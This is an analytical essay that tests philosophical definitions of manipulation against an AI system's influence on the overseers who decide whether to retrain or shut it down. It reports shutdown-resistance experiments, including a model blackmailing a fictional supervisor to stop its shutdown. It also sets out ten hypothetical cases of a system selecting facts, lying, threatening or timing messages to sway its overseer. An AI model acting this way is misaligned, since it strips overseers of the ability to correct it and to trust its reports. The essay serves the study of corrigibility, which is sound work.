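# Philosophical accounts of manipulation applied to AI influence on overseers

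## What corrigibility asks of an AI's influence, and ten test cases

A corrigible AI system tolerates or assists correction and does not undermine it. Its overseers are the people with the authority to retrain, restrict, modify or shut down the system. An overseer's choice whether to do any of these things is a correction decision. She may well make it with the system's own reports, logs and answers to her questions in front of her, so the system has some influence over what happens to it. Under the best-known definition of corrigibility, the system must not use that influence to manipulate. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation since the late 1970s, often with advertising, medical consent or politics in mind, and they have not agreed. Overseers need to know whether any of these philosophical accounts can be used to distinguish a system's acceptable arguments from influence that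 a corrigible system has to avoid.

### Why a system might influence its overseers

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function U, which scores outcomes by how well they serve the agent's goal. Suppose the agent learns that its programmers meant it to maximise a different function, U*. Once they rewrite it, it will stop working for U, and the world will probably end up scoring worse on U. The agent therefore has some reason to prevent the rewrite, including by getting the programmers to believe that they wanted U all along. The argument does not depend on what U contains, so Soares and colleagues expect it to hold for almost any goal. Shutdown is the simplest case, since a system that is off does nothing further for U.

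They make the incentive exact in a small model with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. If they leave it, the agent gets the value of its ordinary task. If they press it, the agent shuts down and gets a fixed payoff c. Now compare a default action with a second action that costs the task an amount χ but raises the probability that the programmers leave the button alone from p to p + δ. Write v for the value of the task after the second action. The agent prefers the second action exactly when

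δ(v − c) > pχ

The left side is what the agent gains from the smaller chance of shutdown, and the right side is what it loses by acting. Suppose the task is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 4, and the chance of shutdown is 50 per cent. An action would cut that chance to 30 per cent but lower the task's value by 1. The expected value is 7 without the action and 7.5 with it, so the agent acts to influence the programmers. If shutdown is worth 14 instead, the incentive reverses. An action that raises the chance of shutdown to 70 per cent and lowers the task's value by 1 now has an expected value of 12.5, compared with 12 for not acting. The agent then has a reason to bring about its own shutdown, if necessary by doing harm to alarm the programmers.

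Soares and colleagues also tried to make the agent indifferent to shutdown by raising its utility for being shut down to what it would expect if the button were not pressed. That agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. If it is offered a coin toss worth 10 units of utility on heads and none on tails, it will build a small arm that presses the button on tails, because it then counts only the outcome where the coin lands heads.

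Researchers disagree about how far any of this applies to real systems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) grants that staying switched on may help with many individual goals. But an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and it does not follow that such an agent will avoid shutdown on balance. He also finds the experimental evidence limited. In a test by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next one would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models found a way to keep answering in 88 to 95 per cent of cases. An instruction to comply reduced that rate to 2 per cent or less for two of them, but only to 72 per cent for the third, Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down,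 or why.

In that test, the models evaded a script, and there was no overseer to influence. An experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), which Thorstad also describes, is closer to the present subject. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is one contrived scenario, so it is weak evidence of how often systems would do this in use. But it shows that a system can aim its influence at a decision about correcting it, which is enough to raise the problem of manipulation.

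### A ban without a definition

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set at least four requirements:

1. The system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least notify the programmers of the breakage.
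4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

The second requirement is the one that bears on influence over overseers, but Soares and colleagues never say what counts as manipulating a programmer. They come nearest in the toy model, where "manipulative" is their label for the action that gives up some task value to make the button press less likely. They add that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make a subagent corrigible, which might help convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible. The agent would then have given something up and made shutdown less likely without manipulating anyone. Readers can distinguish the two actions only by their own prior sense of the word "manipulative".

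Later work has mostly not filled this gap. Thorstad restates the four requirements and sets the second aside as beyond his scope. The alignment wiki Arbital applies the ban especially to manipulation about properties of the agent that might cause its operators to modify it, but does not define manipulation. The formal definition of shutdown control in *Human Control* (2023) allows for some other forms of manipulation, and Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, requires the system's messages to be true.

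A definition of manipulation would help even if it should not be used to write penalties into an AI's utility function. Soares and colleagues argue against such penalties for deception and manipulation. They say an agent that still wants to keep its current utility function will search for exotic ways of affecting its programmers' beliefs that fall outside the penalised definition, and that code running such a search is dangerous even if the search fails. They would rather build a system that never has the incentive to deceive or manipulate. Such a system would still have to choose what to tell an overseer who asks, and its testers would still have to decide which answers to count against it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the difficulty of defining "manipulation" also makes it harder to monitor a system for manipulative outputs.

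### Between persuasion and coercion

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion offers reasons that the target can assess, while coercion uses a threat or force that leaves the target no reasonable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with a man called Irving, who has failed to give Tonya convincing reasons to do what he wants and is unwilling to force her. He can still charm her, exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement, or let her know that he will sulk.

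AI researchers have adopted the contrast between manipulation and rational persuasion without agreeing on where to draw the line. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without her full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as honest and rational argument that leads her to endorse her new belief authentically. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or depreciates the target's capacity to reason, and rational persuasion as influence that has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence withstands her scrutiny. These definitions can classify the same influence differently, for instance when the target is well aware of an influence but it still clouds her judgement. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how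 to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

Defining manipulation as any influence other than rational persuasion or coercion makes the category far too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several counterexamples: a graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs, even when it tells the viewer nothing new; an appeal to the Golden Rule, which invites someone to imagine being on the receiving end; and dressing well for an interview, which is hardly evidence of what the candidate is like on other days. None of these is a threat, and all of them work at least partly by something other than reasons, but calling them manipulation would be odd. Anyone who accepted this definition and also held that manipulation is always wrong would have to conclude that rational persuasion is the only legitimate influence.

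The problem is worse for an AI system, because it cannot answer a question without choosing an order, a length and a tone, all of which may influence the reader. A surgeon faces the same problem. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent fatality rate, and the surgeon has to put one figure first. If every such effect were manipulation, a system could avoid manipulating people only by staying silent. But these effects are not necessarily harmless when someone chooses them on purpose. Passengers on a packed subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but the crowding does not excuse a man who uses it to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

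The leftover definition also has the opposite fault. It excludes rational persuasion from the start, so no good argument can count as manipulation. A system may or may not be able to manipulate an overseer with true premises and a valid inference, but the way we classify types of influence should not settle that question.

### Two questions and three demands

The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong and why. An example shows why the two should be kept apart. Suppose Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in the city, and Irving, her interrogator, plays on her guilt to find out where it is. He seems to have manipulated her, and he also seems to have been justified. Philosophers who agree that he manipulated her can still disagree about whether the manipulation was wrong. Some would say that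 it was wrong to a degree (wrong *pro tanto*) but that the lives saved outweighed the wrong. Others would say that the usual presumption against manipulation does not hold in such a case, so there was nothing wrong to outweigh.

With overseers, the identification question has to come first. The second requirement of Soares and colleagues makes no exception for manipulation in a good cause, and such an exception would be risky. A system that may manipulate its overseers whenever it judges the stakes high enough relies on its own judgement of the stakes, and a fault in that judgement may be what the overseers want to correct. It would not help to merge the identification question with the question of whether the influence is wrong, by defining manipulation as wrongful influence. Allen Wood objects to such definitions because he thinks moral argument should start from objective facts that give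 us reasons to condemn something. They also create a practical problem for an overseer, who would have to settle the ethics of the case before she could find out whether anyone had manipulated her.

To be useful to overseers, an account of manipulation must meet three demands. It must let overseers hear the system's reasons. It must forbid steering, meaning here influence that pushes overseers toward a particular decision about correcting the system, regardless of what the reasons support. And people must be able to apply it without already knowing whether the correction is right.

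The demand about reasons matters because fault reports can be mistaken, and the system may hold the only evidence that one is. A rule requiring it to keep quiet would lead to bad corrections, and would be in tension with the requirements that a corrigible system preferably assist its programmers and tell them when a safety measure breaks. Bengio and colleagues expect that measures against manipulation will likely curtail beneficial educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI. An overseer would similarly be worse off if she lost her best source of information about a fault.

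"Steering" is a neutral word. An account may hold that only some steering is manipulative, but it then needs another reason for ruling out the rest. Soares and colleagues use the verb in much this sense, for an agent that "steers towards" whichever side of the button it expects to yield more utility. The term covers pushing an overseer towards a correction as well as away from one. Ruling out steering can also conflict with the first demand, since any reason worth hearing tends to influence the person who hears it. An account has to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence by how it works or what it responds to, because good and bad arguments can both change an overseer's mind.

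As for the last demand, a test that accepts influence if it leads to the right decision would not help before the decision, because the overseer is still trying to find out whether the system is faulty. If the system is faulty, its own view of the matter may result from the fault. An account must also be usable both by the system as it chooses what to say and by the person who later reviews the record. If the account depends on what the system intended, the reviewer needs evidence of that intention, which a transcript may not contain.

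### The ten cases

In all ten cases, an overseer named Mara has received a report that a system is faulty and must decide by Friday whether to retrain it. Only the description of the sound-argument case includes where the report came from and whether it was any good. Most of the others leave open whether retraining would be a mistake, which Mara doesn't know either.

| Case | What happens | What the case isolates |
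|---|---|---|
| 1. The sound argument | The system shows Mara checkable logs proving that the fault report came from a broken test. | Influence by good reasons that the overseer can verify. |
| 2. The selected facts | The system reports only the true test results that favour leaving it alone. | Selection, without any false statement. |
| 3. The false forecast | The system says that retraining will corrupt customer data, which is false. In one version it knows this; in the other it is sincere. | Falsehood, and the difference that the system's knowledge makes. |
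| 4. The plea | The system openly says that it does not want to be retrained and asks Mara to reconsider. | An undisguised appeal that offers no evidence about the fault. |
| 5. The threat | The system says that it will expose a mistake of Mara's if she goes ahead. | Pressure, without any attempt to change her mind about the fault. |
| 6. The tired overseer | The system makes a true and relevant case at the hour when it predicts that Mara will be least critical. | Timing, with nothing wrong in the content. |
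| 7. The learned flattery | Training on approval has given the system a warm manner that makes Mara lenient. It has no aim concerning her decision. | An effect on the decision without an intention behind it. |
| 8. The chosen argument | The system gives a sound argument, but only because it predicts that this one will work. It would have used a bad one that worked better. | The basis on which the system picks its argument, with nothing wrong in the argument. |
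| 9. The full calendar | The system says nothing false but schedules work so that retraining by Friday becomes costly. | A change in Mara's circumstances in place of a change in her beliefs. |
| 10. The exaggerated warning | The system overstates its own danger so that Mara will correct it. | Steering towards correction. |

Some of the cases differ from the sound argument in only one respect. In the chosen argument case, Mara might read the same words and check the same logs, and the only difference would be that the system would have said something else if that had worked better. The philosopher Claudia Mills has written that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and the system in this case has that causal interest even though the reasons it gives are not defective. The tired overseer case could also use the same words as the sound argument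 and differ only in the hour at which Mara reads them.

The threat resembles what Claude 4 did to the fictional supervisor. Whether it amounts to coercion depends on how much exposure would harm Mara, since if she is hiding only a small mistake, she can still reasonably retrain the system and admit the mistake.

The learned flattery can arise without a scheming system, and it has some basis in how developers train current systems. Bengio and colleagues report that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly, may reward it for manipulating users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar puzzle about an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps the ones that raise a target such as purchases. The algorithm could easily end up with tricks that we would call manipulation if a person had picked them.

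The full calendar is an instance of situational manipulation, getting someone to act by changing her options or circumstances rather than her beliefs or feelings. Joel Rudinow's example from 1978 is a malingerer who wants a bed on a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer into believing he is about to kill himself, and the officer takes him in and requests his admission. The psychiatrist on duty sees through the act, but her hospital's rules oblige her to admit him anyway. Many people would say that he manipulated both of them, although he deceived only the officer. Mills would rather reserve the word "manipulation" for influence on the target's inner states, so it is disputed whether cases like the full calendar count as manipulation.

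The exaggerated warning corresponds to the other half of the toy model, in which a high enough payoff for shutdown gives the agent a reason to get its programmers to press the button. If Mara retrains a sound system because its exaggerated warning frightened her, the system has still chosen her decision for her, and she may throw away a week's work or a good model unnecessarily. This case is easy to overlook because a system that asks for correction looks safe.

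## Influence that bypasses or impairs reasoning

Many philosophers distinguish persuasion from manipulation by whether the influence works through a person's judgement. Someone given an argument can examine it, and her assessment determines how far it moves her. A manipulator, on this view, either bypasses her judgement or impairs it so that it lets the influence through. This view appeals to people concerned with oversight because an overseer has her role on the strength of her judgement about correction, which people trust more than the system's. If influence gets past that judgement, she keeps only formal control.

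Philosophers have made this idea precise in three main ways. On the bypass view, manipulation bypasses or corrupts deliberation. On the hidden-influence view, the manipulated person does not know what is influencing her. On the interference view, a manipulator interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, and so uses her reasoning for his own ends rather than disabling it.

### Going around deliberation

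The purest examples of bypassing come from thought experiments. Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) uses one from Harry Frankfurt, in which a man called Black determines Jones's choices by controlling what happens in Jones's brain. In another, from Alfred Mele, a dean has psychologists brainwash an academic into working harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds subliminal advertising as it is popularly, and probably inaccurately, thought to work. In each example, the victim's own thinking contributes nothing to what she does. Eric Cave extends the idea to motives a person is unaware of, which he distinguishes from her conscious concerns. He calls influence that engages these unconscious motives "motive manipulation", but does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

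If manipulation had to bypass deliberation entirely, very little would count as manipulation. None of Irving's tactics against Tonya would qualify, since she still thinks about what to do when he nags her or makes her feel guilty. Most of the ten cases involving Mara would not qualify either. The threat, for example, would fail if Mara could not work out how exposure would harm her. The learned flattery comes closest to bypassing deliberation, at least if the system's warmth appeals to a wish to be liked that she does not know she has.

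Joseph Raz and Allen Wood give less extreme accounts of manipulation. Raz says that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Wood says it can "circumvent or subvert" rational decision-making. On these accounts, influence can work through someone's deliberation and still be manipulative if it damages that deliberation.

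Many ordinary cases fit this account. In one of Gorin's examples, officials want a law that will tighten their hold on power and enrich their patrons. They first use a compliant press to frighten the public, then present the law as a security measure. Frightened people tend to give too much weight to anything that promises safety, so the officials have made people worse at judging the law before asking them to support it. In another example, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to a play. On the way, he sets off his companion's compulsion to check the stove, and they miss the play. She still thought she should go, but she could no longer act on her decision.

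Gorin nevertheless thinks the view is false, and he tests several readings of it in turn. He defines rational capacities as the abilities to revise beliefs logically, to judge options by one's own beliefs and values, to adjust those beliefs and values to new information, and to act on the result. In his main example against bypassing, Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones quotes Scripture whenever he defends his platform, although he doubts that God exists. The voters conclude that he is like them and take this as a reason to vote for him. Jones has plausibly manipulated them, yet his plan depends on their reasoning, because it would fail if they could not draw that inference.

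A defender can concede this and say that Jones subverted the voters' reasoning without bypassing it, but then she has to explain what subversion is. It cannot just be producing fear, compulsion or some other state that stops people thinking properly, because a manipulator may exploit a weakness that is already there. Gorin imagines a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient insists on a treatment that he considers futile and does not intend to provide. He tells her its death rate instead of its survival rate, and this framing is enough to make her turn it down. He did not frighten or confuse her to make her susceptible to the framing, since most people already are.

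So perhaps subversion is any process that prevents a person's rational capacities from doing their job, which is to help her achieve her ends in the light of what she believes and values. This covers the doctor. But a doctor might use the same framing trick on a severely depressed patient, to help her make a choice that agrees with her considered judgement and that her depression has put out of reach. Gorin thinks that this too is manipulation, although here the trick does the work that her own reasoning cannot manage. (He goes on to argue that even a sound argument can manipulate.)

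The example of the depressed patient will not persuade everyone, since a defender may deny that helpful framing is manipulative. The election example is harder to answer. A defender could say that Jones subverts the voters' reasoning by giving them a false belief to reason from. But if that were enough for subversion, every innocent mistake that one person passes on to another would be manipulation. If an honest newspaper had misreported his religion, for example, the voters would have reasoned from the same false belief, but nobody would have manipulated them.

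The tired overseer presents a different difficulty. The system did not make Mara tired, just as the doctor did not make his patient susceptible to framing, so whether it subverted her reasoning depends on whether her tiredness kept her from reasoning properly. Suppose she accepts the system's case at eleven at night and rereads it the next morning. If she accepts it again, her tiredness made no difference, but if she notices a gap in the argument, it did. The system behaved identically and for the same purpose in both cases, so a test based only on the effect on Mara would ban its conduct in one and allow it in the other.

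If the view counts every non-rational influence as perverting deliberation, it also classifies harmless influences as manipulation, such as graphic pictures of a smoker's lungs. One remedy is to count fitting emotions as part of reason, so that fear of a real danger is a rational response to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone must then say which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer. The remedy would therefore help little with the plea, which may move Mara to pity. To classify it, she would already have to know whether pity has any place in a decision about a faulty system.

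### Hidden influence

In 1981, the political theorist Alan Ware offered a more tractable version, in which a manipulated person does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum developed the best-known recent form of this view in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. The influence is covert if she is not conscious of how it affects her and could not easily become aware of it if she tried to understand what was affecting her decision.

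The view that manipulation is hidden influence explains why people who discover that someone manipulated them feel played, as Susser and colleagues put it, whereas people under coercion usually know what is happening and resent the constraint. It also brings lies, framing effects and sly appeals to guilt under one description. The best argument for it is that people can correct for an influence only if they notice it. A person who knows that something is influencing her can treat it as one more fact about her situation, and discount it or ask for a second opinion. An overseer who notices an attempt to sway her also gains evidence about the system she is judging.

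The view gives definite answers in several of Mara's cases. The plea is open, so it is not manipulation. The threat is not manipulation either, because it cannot work unless the system announces it. This result seems acceptable when the threat is serious enough to be coercion. If the threat is milder, an overseer could not object to it under a ban on manipulation and would have to appeal to the separate requirement that the system tolerate correction.

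The hidden-influence view handles the case of the tired overseer better than the bypass view does. Mara can see the argument and when it arrived, but not that the system chose the time because it expected her to be less critical. Such a prediction is plausible. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described an alleged ability to detect when teenage users felt stressed, overwhelmed or useless. Facebook said that it had never used this to target advertisements at them. A system that handles an overseer's messages and calendar could have comparable information about her. The hidden-influence view's verdict also stays the same if Mara turns out to have read the argument carefully, because it depends on what the system concealed.

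Disclosure may not solve the problem, because a person who knows about an influence still needs the energy to correct for it. Suppose the system tells Mara that it is writing now because she is tired and therefore more likely to agree. She could wait until she has rested to decide, but if she is exhausted, she might agree anyway.

Critics of the view that manipulation must be hidden usually point to everyday tactics. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation. Gorin also describes an office worker who competes with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. He keeps drinking in front of her and offering her drinks until she relapses, and he makes no secret of why. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most supposed cases of open manipulation, the manipulator has tried to conceal his strategy and failed. They regard the attempt at concealment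 as central, but say that, strictly speaking, he succeeds in manipulating only if his target remains unaware. The difference between attempted and successful manipulation would matter little for a corrigible system, because the requirement set by Soares and colleagues already forbids attempts. But Susser and colleagues' reply does not fit the office worker, who never tried to hide anything. A defender could say instead that his colleague either could not resist, in which case he coerced her, or could have resisted and acted on a bad reason. This answer is consistent, but it implies that he did not manipulate her.

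Other writers hold that manipulation conceals the intention behind the influence rather than the influence itself. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects false intentions, as Iago does when he poses as Othello's friend. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator's methods obscure his intentions and let him deny them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what the teenager wants, and it isn't obvious that the nagging would stop being manipulative if the teenager could not plausibly deny it.

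How convincing these examples are depends on how much one trusts the intuition that they are manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, warn that the intuitions philosophers use to test definitions may be peculiar to philosophers from Western, educated and rich societies. Whether or not nagging counts as manipulation, an overseer has to worry about a system that nags her until she gives up, and the hidden-influence view provides no objection to such a system.

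### Knowing that, without knowing how

Mara has probably read that AI systems may try to avoid correction, so she may well suspect, or even know, that the system is trying to influence her. But she can't tell which features of its messages are influencing her, so it is unclear whether the influence counts as hidden.

Susser and colleagues define a covert influence as one that works "in a way" the person is not aware of, which suggests that she must be aware of the means and that a general suspicion is not enough. Ware's condition suggests the same, since it refers to how someone is influencing her. This reading makes sense because a person who knows the means is better able to correct for the influence. Suppose the system ran twenty tests on itself and reports the twelve it passed. If Mara knows that it reports only passes and that there were twenty tests, she can work out that it failed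 eight. If she knows only that the system may be trying to influence her, she has no idea how much to discount what it tells her. She could ignore all of it, but then she would also ignore checkable logs that prove the fault report wrong.

However, awareness of the means of influence cannot require a full understanding of them. Cass Sunstein raised this problem about the graphic warnings on cigarette packets. If an influence is hidden until people know the psychological mechanism behind it, a government would have to explain the mechanism on the packet to avoid covert influence. Few people could say why one sentence convinces them more than another, so if awareness required full understanding, almost all influence would be covert, including that of an ordinary well-written report.

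One reply is that people rely on rough assumptions about why they are being shown a message. A smoker who sees the picture assumes, correctly, that a health authority wants to put him off smoking by informing and disgusting him. On this view, an influence is hidden when the assumptions a person would naturally make about it are wrong in a way that matters to her decision. This gives reasonable results for Mara. She would assume that the system sent its argument when it finished writing it, which is false in the tired overseer case, and that a summary of test results includes the bad ones, which is false in the selected facts case. Her assumptions about the plea and the threat would be true. But natural assumptions come from dealing with people. Mara knows roughly why a colleague puts one point before another, but she may have no good idea why a language model does, and then she has no settled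 assumption that could turn out to be wrong.

The word "easily" also raises a problem, because whether Mara could easily discover an influence depends on her resources and time. In the selected facts case, she might only need to open a folder that contains every test result. If the system controls the folder, she might need an engineer and two weeks, when she has only until Friday. The same report could therefore be covert for one overseer and not for another, or stop being covert when her employer buys better monitoring tools. It would be strange for an act to stop being manipulation for that reason. A more plausible test is whether the system was trying to keep Mara from noticing, and Susser and colleagues make such attempted concealment central. But a reviewer would then need evidence of what the system was trying to do. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this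 text is good evidence only to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

### Interfering with a person's response to her reasons

The election and the guilt trip both suggest that a manipulator's effect on a person's reasoning matters more than whether he bypasses it or acts covertly. Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that manipulation, or at least some types of it, involves intentionally using non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Requiring that deliberation get worse excludes harmless cases, such as a picture of a diseased lung that helps a smoker give proper weight to a danger he knew about but kept ignoring. It also allows for open tactics, since a guilt trip can distort someone's thinking even when she knows what is going on. But Hanna's wording still requires non-rational means, and true test results do not seem to be one, so it could fail to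 cover manipulation through selected facts.

Massimo Renzo drops that requirement in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), which defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. They can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. His earlier paper, *Manipulation and Liability to Defensive Harm* (2021), illustrates both. Someone might exploit a colleague's insecurity to make him oppose an anti-discrimination policy that he has reason to support. Or she might get him to support it only because doing so will impress his boss.

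Not every way of making people fall short is manipulation. Renzo notes that he could stop someone from acting on her reasons by getting her drunk or hitting her on the head, whereas a manipulator needs her to keep thinking. Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy painting his aunt's fence, and his friends decide for themselves that they want to spend the afternoon painting it. Jones's voters also fit this description, because he gets their votes through their reasoning, so the example supports Renzo's view as well as counting against the bypass view.

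In the 2025 paper, Renzo connects this to Immanuel Kant's prohibition on treating a person merely as a means. A manipulator takes over someone's capacity to act for reasons and turns it to his own ends. Renzo thinks this is true even when the manipulation is for the target's good. Someone who tricks a friend into pursuing a goal she already wants to reach has adopted her happiness as his end, but he has also taken from her the choice of whether and how to pursue it. The same reasoning applies to an overseer. Suppose Mara reads the system's report, thinks it over and signs the form that leaves the system unchanged. An auditor would find that she deliberated before signing. But if the system arranged the report so that she would reach this decision whatever the evidence, it has used the deliberation that was supposed to check it.

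The interference view also explains why the system's timing was wrong even on the night when Mara would have agreed anyway. The system picked an hour when she would be tired so that she would examine its argument less carefully than it deserved. If she accepted the argument because she was tired, she did so for the wrong reason, even if the argument contained a better one. This seems to count as interference even though the system only sent a message when she happened to be weak. It would be odd to require a manipulator to create a weakness when he could just as well exploit an existing one, and that requirement would also rule out the case of the doctor and his patient.

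But the view depends heavily on intention. Renzo imagines that Al gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. In one version, Al dislikes Clint and knows the evidence is false. In another, he has made an honest and reasonable mistake. In a third, there is no Al, and an optical illusion misleads her. Bianca has equally good grounds for killing Clint in all three, and Renzo accepts that she exercises her own agency no less when Al deceives her than when the illusion does. Yet only the malicious Al manipulates her. The two versions of the false forecast differ in the same way, and Mara could not tell them apart by reading the message. The view also would not apply to the learned flattery, because the system has no aim concerning her decision.

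### Which reasons count

We can't say that someone has fallen short of her reasons without knowing what her reasons are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the main open question for the interference view, because philosophers distinguish many kinds of reasons, including objective and subjective, moral and prudential. Which kind we choose changes the verdict in three of Mara's cases.

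When the system selects which facts Mara sees, every result in front of her favours leaving it alone, and she does. If her reasons are subjective, and so depend on the information she has, she has responded to them perfectly well. The system would then have interfered with nothing, which can't be right. If her reasons are objective, and so depend on all the facts, the verdict depends on whether the system is really faulty. If it is, the selection has led her away from what she has reason to do. If it isn't, the selection has led her to the right decision, and it is debatable whether she made it for the right reason. On the objective reading, then, a reviewer would have to establish whether the fault is real before she could say whether the system manipulated Mara. An account meant to help with a correction decision has to be usable before then.

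A standard between these two would serve overseers better. A reviewer could ask what Mara would have had reason to do given the evidence the system had. The reviewer could compare the results the system had with those it passed on, and judge whether the missing ones would have made a difference to a careful reader. The reviewer could do this without knowing whether the fault is real. The system could leave material out, since handing over everything would give Mara too many logs to read, but only if the omissions did not change the case. Renzo's definition allows this reading but does not require it, and a reviewer would still have to show that the system left the results out in order to mislead.

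Renzo distinguishes manipulation that changes what someone has reason to do from manipulation that changes only how she perceives her reasons. An army does the first when it places civilians in front of its soldiers so that the enemy has reason not to shoot. Renzo doubts that the two are the same phenomenon, and the 2021 account covers only the second. The threat resembles the human shield because it gives Mara a real prudential reason to leave the system alone, to avoid embarrassment, and she sees that reason accurately. If all her reasons count, giving in may be a correct response to them. If only reasons that bear on the fault count, the system has pushed her to decide on grounds that an overseer should ignore, and the threat comes much closer to the wrong-reason half of Renzo's definition. The full calendar works in the same way, since the burden of retraining by Friday is real once the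 system has created it.

Whether the plea gives Mara a moral reason depends on whether an AI system's wishes carry moral weight, which is disputed. Those who think they carry some weight will say that a system that kept quiet would be withholding a reason from her. Renzo's definition does not settle the dispute. But under his definition, even if the wishes carry no weight, the system manipulates Mara by stating them only if it means her to give them more weight than they deserve.

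## Influence as trickery

Judging whether a system intends Mara to give its wishes more weight than they deserve requires a standard for how much weight they deserve. Philosophers who treat manipulation as trickery hold that a manipulator gets someone into a faulty mental state, meaning a belief, emotion, desire or pattern of attention that falls short of the standard for its kind. Deception is the special case in which the faulty state is a false belief.

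This account overlaps with Renzo's, because a person in a faulty state will often respond badly to her reasons. But it gives a reviewer more specific questions to ask, namely what Mara believed, felt or attended to, and whether any of it was faulty.

### From false beliefs to faulty states

In 1980, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that manipulation is always deceptive. Vance Kasten also tied manipulation to misleading people that year, but some of his examples involve inappropriate guilt as well as false belief. Robert Noggle developed this broader idea in a 1996 paper that most later versions take as their starting point. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that each have an ideal setting, and describes manipulative action as the attempt to move someone's levers away from those settings.

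*Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan, 2023) defends a version of this account and goes through Noggle's standards. Beliefs should be true. If the system tells Mara that retraining will corrupt customer data, and knows that it won't, it is trying to make her beliefs worse. Attention should go to whatever is relevant to the decision. Mara could fall short of this standard without believing anything false, for instance if the system kept mentioning how long retraining takes until she thought more about the schedule than about the fault. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it, so she would fall short if a trivial fault terrified her or a serious one left her calm. Desires should follow a person's beliefs about what she has reason to do. If Mara has concluded that she should retrain the system, and it tempts her with the thought of a free weekend, it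 strengthens a desire that she thinks should not decide the matter.

On this account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which it moves someone, so not every appeal to feeling is manipulative. Noggle imagines a speaker who describes starving children vividly so that his listener will take their suffering as seriously as he thinks she should. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and denies that it is manipulation.

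Barnhill compares two cases in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. In the first, a father thinks his daughter's trip to Brazil is too expensive. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt. In the second, the daughter has embezzled money, and he spends the weekend telling her that she did wrong, until guilt makes her return it. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation, because the father thinks the guilt he causes is excessive in that case but not in the second.

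Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows that they are bad. The false forecast fits this description when it is given knowingly. Barnhill finds the description too narrow because it leaves out manipulation that offers no reasons, such as baking cookies before an open house so that the smell will attract buyers. Similarly, a system that adopted a soothing tone to calm Mara down would not be giving her reasons, but it could still leave her calmer than she should be.

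Noggle, in *Manipulation*, his book of 2025, now calls his theory the Mistake Account. It defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. In trickery, the mistake is the adoption of a faulty mental state. (To cover pressure, he adds the mistake of acting against one's better judgement.)

### Whose standard decides

People disagree about which facts are relevant and which emotions fit, so the account needs to specify whose standard counts. In 1996, Noggle considered an objective standard, the target's own standard and the influencer's. He doubted that there is an objective standard for emotions, since reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. He rejected the target's standard because an influencer who didn't know it could not know whether she was manipulating anyone. He therefore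 settled on the influencer's standard. As Werner (2024) defines it in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, an influencer manipulates a person if she intentionally makes that person's attitudes conform less closely than they otherwise would to what she considers ideal for that person.

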